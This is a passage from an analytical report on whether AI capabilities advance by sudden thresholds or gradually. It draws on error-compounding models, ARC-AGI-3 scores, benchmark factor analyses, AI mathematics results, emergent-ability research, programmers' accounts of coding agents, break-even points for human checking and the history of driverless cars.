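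In the simple model, repairing a mistake helps as much as avoiding it. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step. It has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, compared with 69 steps if it repaired none of its mistakes.

### When checking stops errors from compounding

Someone other than the agent can also catch its mistakes, and catching them early greatly reduces the number of steps needed. Take a task of 690 steps and an agent that gets 99% of steps right. Suppose that checks are perfect and that after a failed check the agent redoes every step since the last check it passed. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has about a one in a thousand chance of passing, so it will need about 1,000 attempts, or 700,000 steps, on average. If a check comes after every 69 steps, each block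 of 69 passes about half the time and needs two attempts on average, so the agent finishes in about 1,400 steps.

The amount of work grows exponentially with the length of the task unless there are frequent checks, which keep the growth proportional. This is why programmers run tests after each change and banks reconcile their accounts daily.

Voting can serve as a check when no other exists. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) showed this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, along with the current position and the rule for choosing a move. Since no copy saw a long history, none could be misled by earlier mistakes. The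 system discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, and kept asking for more until one move led every other by a fixed number of votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who plays until he is *k* coins up or *k* coins down. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and if in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

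1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about a one in 10^4577 chance of finishing a puzzle of about a million moves without an error. Voting improves these odds by having the model answer each move repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. A lead of three leaves about one wrong move in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing. A lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes just over four answers per move on average.

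Voting can make error rates as low as anyone likes, but only if the right answer is the most common one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of long tasks. Suppose a step is misleading, and the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If voting continues until one answer leads by four votes, the right answer wins only 16% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. Voting therefore corrects random slips but makes a mistake more likely when the model makes it most of the time. On the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 never solved, a vote among copies of GPT-5 would presumably have chosen a wrong answer every time.

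The puzzle also differs from most long jobs in that the researchers knew in advance how to divide it. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent has to decide for itself what the steps are, and even repeated checks of the later steps may not catch a bad decision. Meyerson and colleagues showed that a model with a modest error rate can carry out a very long plan, but they did not test whether it could have made the plan.

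Checking can stop errors from compounding only if a mistake is visible before much other work depends on it and the agent can undo it. The checker must also be able to catch mistakes the agent misses, and the agent must be able to get the step right at least some of the time. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions unusually well, but a company's negotiations with a supplier often don't, because the company can't withdraw a careless offer.

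METR's newest tests show how hard it is to find a checker for work that depends on judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Generating a hundred designs and keeping the best would help only if some were good and a checker could recognize them. Models did worse than people when they had to score philosophical arguments, which is a reason to doubt that another model could do the checking.

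## Whether ability carries over to new kinds of task

If AI systems have a general mechanism for solving problems, they should do well on tasks unlike any they trained on, and training in one field should help in others. If progress is piecemeal, each ability should depend on what developers trained the system to do. The two views often predict the same results on familiar tasks, so unfamiliar ones are a better test.

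It is hard to decide what counts as a new kind of task, since even a newly invented game may resemble others that a system knows. Christiano's gradual view also allows ability to carry over, as long as it does so weakly at first. If a system went from almost no transfer to a great deal in one step, that would be evidence against his view.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought skill was a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by giving a system more practice. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, but one learned it in 20 games and the other in 20 million. A test of skill would rate them the same. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent if it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

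His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Making language models larger helped little, and most approaches scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores rose sharply once models began to reason at length before answering. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, regards this as the point where language models first showed any fluid intelligence.

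This is one of the better candidates for a threshold in mechanism, since a new way of working succeeded where increasing size alone had failed. But another method also worked. In the foundation's 2024 contest, a system that trained briefly on each puzzle as it came up solved more than half of them.

Practice may also explain part of the later progress. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

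### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, and the games use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

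The score for each level compares the player's number of actions with that of a fairly typical successful human:

level score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the human earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

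*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The 100% figure shows that people can learn every game without training, but it isn't an average score, so a typical person may not solve every game.

In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Under the test's formula, a model would get about the same score if it completed the easy first level as efficiently as a person in one game in every 13, and completed nothing else. So in most games, these models learned almost nothing useful.

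### Eight months of scores

The table shows how quickly this changed. The April score comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the July score from The Decoder, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores are the foundation's figures, as quoted by Zvi.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
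| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% was more expensive than human testing, at roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra brought the cost down to about $75 per game.

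The standard setup gives every model the same plain interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply and loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted setup preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Comparing March's 0.5% with November's 100% exaggerates the models' improvement, because the adapted setup also gave them better memory. On the standard setup, the score rose from 0.5% to 70.3%.

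Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected that the adapted setup depends on proprietary software. That seems a less fair test than whether the setup gives away anything about the games, which it doesn't seem to do. In the foundation's earlier experiments with such help, researchers wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's adapted setup, by contrast, worked on nearly all the private games it was tested on.

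Reasoning effort also made little difference once the model could remember its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort with the adapted setup, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. This suggests that it could usually understand an unfamiliar game but often failed to write down what it would need later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup, which would make the gap a real shortcoming. But the gap looks like a weakness in keeping records. It doesn't seem to show that the model can't handle new problems, since people also play these games with their memories intact.

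### A jump or a fast climb?

An exponential curve through the March and July scores would have reached about 33% by early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same setup. ARC Prize calls this a "step-function change", and it could count as a threshold in ability in this report's terms. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the July model may have been smaller or cheaper to run than Astra.

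The scoring also makes progress look more abrupt. Suppose an agent plays as efficiently as a person, must pass each of a game's five levels to reach the next, and has the same chance of passing every level. Its expected score is 2% if that chance is 20%, 12% if it is 50%, and 69% if it is 90%. A steady improvement in learning could therefore leave scores nearly flat for a long time before they rise steeply.

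Other companies' models fill part of the gap. ARC Prize's results page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in late July, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72% in September. The page doesn't list the setup behind each score, so their exact positions on the curve are unclear. Models with middling scores did exist, as Christiano would expect, but of these three only Opus 5 came out before GPT-6 Astra, and by less than six weeks.

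Within single games, AI performance showed something closer to a threshold. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, but once a frontier model understood the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. This sudden improvement reflects how much games of this kind depend on understanding the rules, and is little evidence of how the models acquired the ability to understand them.

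Ruling out practice is harder. Keeping the games private prevents a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. Chollet had this in mind when he predicted in March that a frontier model would master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. He later said that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected, according to a quote in intenex's forum thread. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result is transfer from other work.

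Some models that score well on older puzzles do poorly on newer ones, which gives some reason to doubt that ability transfers in general. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% against 90.4%) but much lower on ARC-AGI-3 (7.8% against 30.2%). The different setups may account for some of this. Still, if skill at inferring rules from grids were one general ability, it should have helped Inkling more on ARC-AGI-3, where the grids move.

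### One factor behind many scores

Another way to look for a general mechanism is to compare many models on many tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a common factor called *g*. Language models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation on standard tests.

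The research group Epoch AI builds on this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number per model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Fitting all the scores together lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. But the formula gives each model only one capability, so the index assumes a common factor and can't be evidence for one. The evidence has to come from how well the formula fits, and from what it leaves unexplained.

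Epoch's Greg Burnham examined that remainder in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general capability, the next most important pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. He named the pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind. Companies had apparently made different choices about what to train, and the resulting differences lasted long enough to show up across many tests.

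A common factor doesn't require a common mechanism. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of exactly the same age. Computing power could have a similar effect in AI. Developers who spend more on training usually also have more data and better methods, so a hundred separate skills could all improve together. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

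In a stronger test, researchers would train several copies of a model with equal computing power, give each extra practice in a different field, and check whether practice in law, for example, also improves performance in chemistry. Large gains in other fields would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If each copy improved only in its own field, the common factor would mostly reflect how much developers spend.

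Models with the same overall index can differ greatly in ways the index doesn't show. Epoch rates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 about equal, according to Zvi. But on a benchmark called GDPx, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment and Fable scored 9.3%. Much of Astra's lead came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

### How uneven the fields are

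METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields by converting scores on other groups' tests into time horizons. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tests of using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly.

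This result partly supports both the threshold view and the gradualist view. The similar growth rates suggest that something shared drives progress in most fields. The difference in levels suggests that it doesn't carry over between fields as freely as human ability does, since a person who can do a two-hour programming job can also click through a web form. At a doubling time of four months, a 40- to 100-fold difference in level amounts to a delay of about two years.

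By late 2026 part of the delay had passed. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Both tests cover large parts of ordinary work. The same model could learn nearly any of the foundation's unfamiliar games.

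AI performance on physical tasks lags further behind but is also improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. A general-purpose model doubling the record is good evidence of transfer if OpenAI did little training on robots, but if it trained heavily on simulated robots, the result is another case of a model improving at what it was trained to do. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same is true of most results from companies that keep their training data secret.

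*ARC-AGI-3* explains the unevenness without assuming that the models lack some faculty. In the foundation's view, reasoning models can automate work in any field that the underlying model knows enough about and where answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a particular field in this way. The paper therefore rejects the idea that AI has a strangely jagged intelligence. The models are still tied to what they trained on, but that now includes chains of reasoning as well as data.

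This account fits the early strength in programming and mathematics, but it doesn't easily explain Astra's success at the foundation's own test. The foundation designed the games so that knowledge would be of little use, and in March it thought that the highly efficient adaptation needed for major innovation was still far off. It can reply that players also learn exactly when they have won a level, so the second condition holds. ARC Prize adds that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and for that reason it doesn't call Astra an AGI.

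### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics meets both conditions better than any other field, and AI has gone furthest there. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked the leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

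An open problem is unfamiliar in one important sense, since no solution exists for a model to have memorized. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 such problems from almost every area of mathematics. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the results weren't confined to a type where speed might matter more than understanding.

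According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), a single model produced the results, mostly from one prompt per problem, with about as much computing power as a publicly available model uses in three hours of work. The same model worked across number theory, graph coloring and matrix multiplication. In the early 2000s, most people would have called this general mathematical ability.

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. It completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of those it tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. A list of them would be very useful for testing Ruthenis's claim that language models only recombine known methods. Failures clustered where a solution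 needs a new concept would support the claim, while failures spread evenly over mathematics might just be the harder problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the hardest case for that claim. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with internal Claude models. According to his account in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work toward the right version of the real problem. Claude then got much further than he had. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related problem, and Claude found a surprising way to imitate a step that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. This can be called recombination in the same sense that much of the best human mathematics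 can.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A skeptic could therefore no longer say that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky concluded that the methods should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI.

### What a checker contributes

Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only where results can be tested. Gary Marcus, who disagrees with him about much else, draws nearly the same limit. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus guessed that the model would do best in fields where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he said that people who inferred general intelligence from the model's performance in mathematics were committing the fallacy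 of composition, which is to assume that a whole must have the qualities of one of its parts.

A checker helps after training as well as during it, because it separates good answers from bad ones. More than nine in ten of the 4,000 attempts by OpenAI's model fell short. A checker makes it possible to pick out the hundreds of theorems among them, which readers could not have done if the model had written up every attempt with equal confidence and nobody could check them. Three of OpenAI's papers later had to be withdrawn, and none of the three had a computer-checked proof.

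Success in mathematics is good evidence about AI's ability in the many other fields where a program can check answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems chosen so that a program can recognize a correct solution. Engineers can likewise write programs to recognize a faster algorithm or a lighter bridge design. This is harder in physics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI should become less powerful as a field depends less on deduction and more on experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the units of text that models process, without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That example is weak, since no human has produced one either, but the general point holds because an experiment may take years to test an idea, while a proof checker can check a proof in minutes.

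Even mathematics includes work that no program can grade. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues also signed, was about the health of the field, but it also suggests a test of generality. If a system chose questions as well as it answered them, that would show that its ability had spread beyond what it could have learned from automated checking.

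Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that ability carries over unevenly between kinds of task. Several mathematicians and researchers told Zvi that it made progress on problems that had stopped other models, one of them after two months of work. The 30-person team at the media company Every, which tried it on coding, design and writing, found it a step backward for writing and said that it stopped too early when building complete programs. These are impressions, not measurements. But if all of this work depended on a single growing ability, a model that improved so much at proofs should not have become worse at writing.

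## How gradual gains can change use suddenly

Steady improvement can look sudden when a test gives no credit until an answer is entirely right, or when people have little use for a system until they can rely on it. People who expect thresholds and people who expect gradual progress can then both take the same event as confirmation.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Language models get smoothly better at predicting text as developers make them larger, but particular abilities don't always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities, which it calls "emergent", where smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On one arithmetic test, which included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and then scores rose sharply.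 LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. The list worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. An addition problem counted as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*⁵. The table applies this to four imaginary models, each larger than the last.

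| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 3% |
| C | 70% | 17% |
| D | 90% | 59% |

Each time the share of correct digits rises by 20 points, the share of correct answers rises by a larger amount than before, first 3 points, then 14, then 42. On a test of 100 problems, model A would most likely score zero and seem unable to add.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit, the jumps in addition and multiplication became smooth curves. Under the original strict scoring, but with many more problems, the small models' scores were low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model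 rates the right option most likely. The figure is less striking if most of the tests used one of those rules anyway, though many tests used several rules.

Researchers have deliberately made gradual improvement look sudden. Small networks that they trained to reproduce pictures improved smoothly, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

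Wei replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. The article points out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. That difference matters to someone studying how models learn, but a bookkeeper can't use either answer. As GPT-3 models got larger, their grasp of digits improved gradually, but their sums went from useless to sometimes useful over a fairly narrow range of model sizes.

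Another of Wei and colleagues' examples suggests that failure does not always mean a model lacks some mechanism. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about three times as many weights.

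### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that every jump was an illusion, and later researchers found some that better scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared their test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of those four were multiple-choice exams, and on these the turning point remained even when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which changes continuously.

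Scores on these four tests rose gradually, without a leap, once they were better than guessing. The tests were also the hardest, covering professional exams and mathematical word problems. Scores may have stayed at the level of guessing at first partly because models have to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question before they can show what they know. But that can't be the whole explanation, since scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

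A different explanation involves luck. Developers usually train only one large model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

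As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually. If it went from 10% to 40% to 70% to 95% over four sizes, a developer who trained one model of each size might see failure, failure, success, success, and conclude that the ability begins at the third size. Another developer with different luck would put it at the second. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum, since no model with fewer than three layers learned the method, but the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes.

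In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. Attention is the part of a language model that selects which earlier words to draw on. The researchers followed models learning simple skills, such as continuing a repeating list of numbers. Each model acquired the skill abruptly, at a moment that depended on its random start, and larger models acquired it sooner on average. At the same moment, several parts of the attention system changed from drawing on all earlier words about equally to drawing on the ones that mattered. When the researchers copied these new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, it gained most of the skill at once.

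This is good evidence that mechanisms inside a model can form at a threshold. But each threshold that Baherwani and colleagues found belongs to one narrow skill, and their largest model had 410 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Many such jumps at different times can add up to a smooth average, as in the imaginary test of 100 skills. None of these experiments found the single broad change that Ruthenis's argument depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, concludes that the way tests are scored explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows in general which ones reflect a new mechanism.

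### What programmers noticed in December 2025

The best-known report of a sudden change in agents comes from Karpathy. In October 2025 he told Patel that people couldn't yet use agents as they would an employee or an intern, because "they just don't work". By January he had changed his mind. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the shares were reversed in December. He called this the biggest change to his coding in about two decades, and thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

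The developer Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in November and December, were only "incrementally better", but that the improvement crossed "an invisible capability line" and opened up many harder coding problems. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also dates the change to November and partly credits Claude Code, the harness around Opus 4.5. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes two steps, one in the summer of 2025 and one around the new year. Its writer guessed that agents had gone from helping with 20% of his coding effort in August to about 60%.

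Karpathy's two statements conflict less than they seem to. In October he was already using coding agents every day and called them extremely impressive, but he denied that they could do an employee's job. In January he was still reviewing the code he described. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and built on them without asking. By February, in a post that Willison quoted, he said more strongly that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

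METR's time horizons show no sudden jump in those months. METR (2026) put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best model should have reached about 380 minutes by late November. Opus 4.5 measured 320 minutes, close to what the older, slower doubling time of seven months would have given. GPT-5.2 measured about six hours in December, also slightly below the 131-day trend. Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours in February, above the roughly nine hours the trend predicted, but that was after the change Karpathy described.

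Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. If progress did speed up, it probably did so earlier. METR's data since 2024 give a doubling time of 89 days, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new estimates, also dates the faster trend to 2024.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to hide a sudden doubling, so the measurements can't rule out a jump. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and an agent could get much better at staying on track in a large, messy project without improving much on these tasks. Some of the difference may come from harnesses, the ordinary software around the models, such as tools that run and verify code. Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to this software in *Misplaced panic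 over AI progress*. Programmers who had given up on agents in the summer may also simply have tried them again in December.

### When it pays to stop checking

The earlier example, in which human review stopped being worth $5 per task as an agent improved, follows a general rule. Suppose that checking a task costs *c* and catches every failure, and that a failure nobody catches costs *F*. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, checking costs *c* per task and not checking costs (1 − *s*)*F* on average. Unchecked work is cheaper once

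*s* > 1 − *c*/*F*

If a check costs $20 and a missed failure costs $2,000, checking saves money only while the system is less than 99% reliable. A sensible manager would therefore check everything at 98.9% reliability and stop checking at 99.1%. The threshold depends on the stakes, as the invented figures in this table show.

| Use | Cost of a check | Cost of a missed failure | Checking stops paying at |
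|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings | $5 | $20 | 75% |
| Fixes to a test version of a website | $20 | $200 | 90% |
| Payments to suppliers | $20 | $2,000 | 99% |
| A company's payroll | $50 | $50,000 | 99.9% |
| Drug doses in a hospital | $20 | $2 million | 99.999% |

Every use has its own break-even point. If these points are spread out, the economy would change gradually, one use after another, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if most of them were between 98.5% and 99.5%, a rise in reliability from 98.5% to 99.5% would change most uses together.

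The money saved by not checking grows gradually. In the $2,000 case, checking and not checking both cost $20 per task at 99% success, and not checking costs $10 at 99.5%. But when the company stops checking, the reviewer's work disappears all at once, along with a limit on growth. If a reviewer can check 50 tasks a day, the company can't give agents more than 50 tasks a day per reviewer until it stops checking.

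This gives a way to judge Karpathy's story. He was deciding whether to let an agent try a job first, rather than whether to check its work, but that choice also has a break-even point. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, he has to do the job himself. Using the agent therefore saves time on average if it succeeds on more than half of the jobs. At a 45% success rate he loses an average of three minutes per job, and at 55% he saves three. If most of his jobs were alike, a small improvement in the success rate could have raised the share he gave to agents from 20% to 80%.

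If Karpathy had switched to agents just as they reached his break-even point, they would have saved him very little at first, but he called the change a huge improvement. He gave the example of a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. Gains that large suggest the agents were well past his break-even point by the time he switched. His account doesn't show whether their ability at his kind of work jumped, or had been rising for months and he was slow to notice.

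Real decisions are less abrupt than the formula suggests, because a company can hand over some work early if the agent can flag the tasks it is unsure about. Suppose the agent in the $2,000 case succeeds 98% of the time, and the 5% of tasks it flags include 80% of its failures. Checking every task costs $20 per task, and checking none costs $40. Checking only the flagged tasks costs an average of $9 per task, made up of $1 for checks and $8 for the failures that slip through. The company can therefore stop checking 95% of the work before the agent reaches a 99% success rate.

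The need to prove reliability can delay the switch. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, the company would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. An agent may therefore be able to do dangerous work alone long before it is allowed to. These figures also assume that failures are independent, but thousands of copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day.

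Price also creates thresholds. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, with the agent cheaper below it and the person cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. The agents started from an entry that people had already refined heavily, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%. As the horizon rises, a manager with a $5,000 project will at some point switch from a person to an agent, and one with a $50,000 project will switch later.

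### Forty years of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest record of going from demonstration to unsupervised use. In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014, Karpathy took a faultless ride through Palo Alto in an early car from Google's project, now Waymo, and thought the product was very close. Waymo began removing the safety drivers from its cars in 2020.

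One perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. A car that makes a serious mistake on one trip in 20 will still give a perfect demonstration 95% of the time, but no city would accept that error rate. Karpathy calls this the "demo-to-product gap" and thinks it is widest where failures have serious consequences.

The results since then are good but small in scale. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. That distance is too short to compare deaths. The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles, so even if the cars killed no one, they would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo had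 about 2,000 cars in commercial service in August 2025, up from about 600 five years before, and planned to build roughly 2,000 more in 2026. General Motors gave up on its own robotaxis in December 2024.

For a passenger, the change is sharp, because the driver's seat is either occupied or empty. Across the country it has been slow, since Waymo adds one area at a time and restricts where its cars can go. When a car can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and request help from a person at a remote center. Karpathy said that companies had moved the driver to where passengers can't see them, although he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. This is another case of the flagging arrangement, since a car that reliably detects when it needs help can do without a driver long before it can handle every street.

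Software agents differ from cars in ways that mostly favor faster change. A new copy of an agent costs very little, while every robotaxi needs a vehicle, sensors and maintenance. Karpathy agreed with Patel about this. A car's computer also has to react within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model it can run, while a coding agent can take an hour. Programmers can test an agent's changes before using them and often undo them afterwards.

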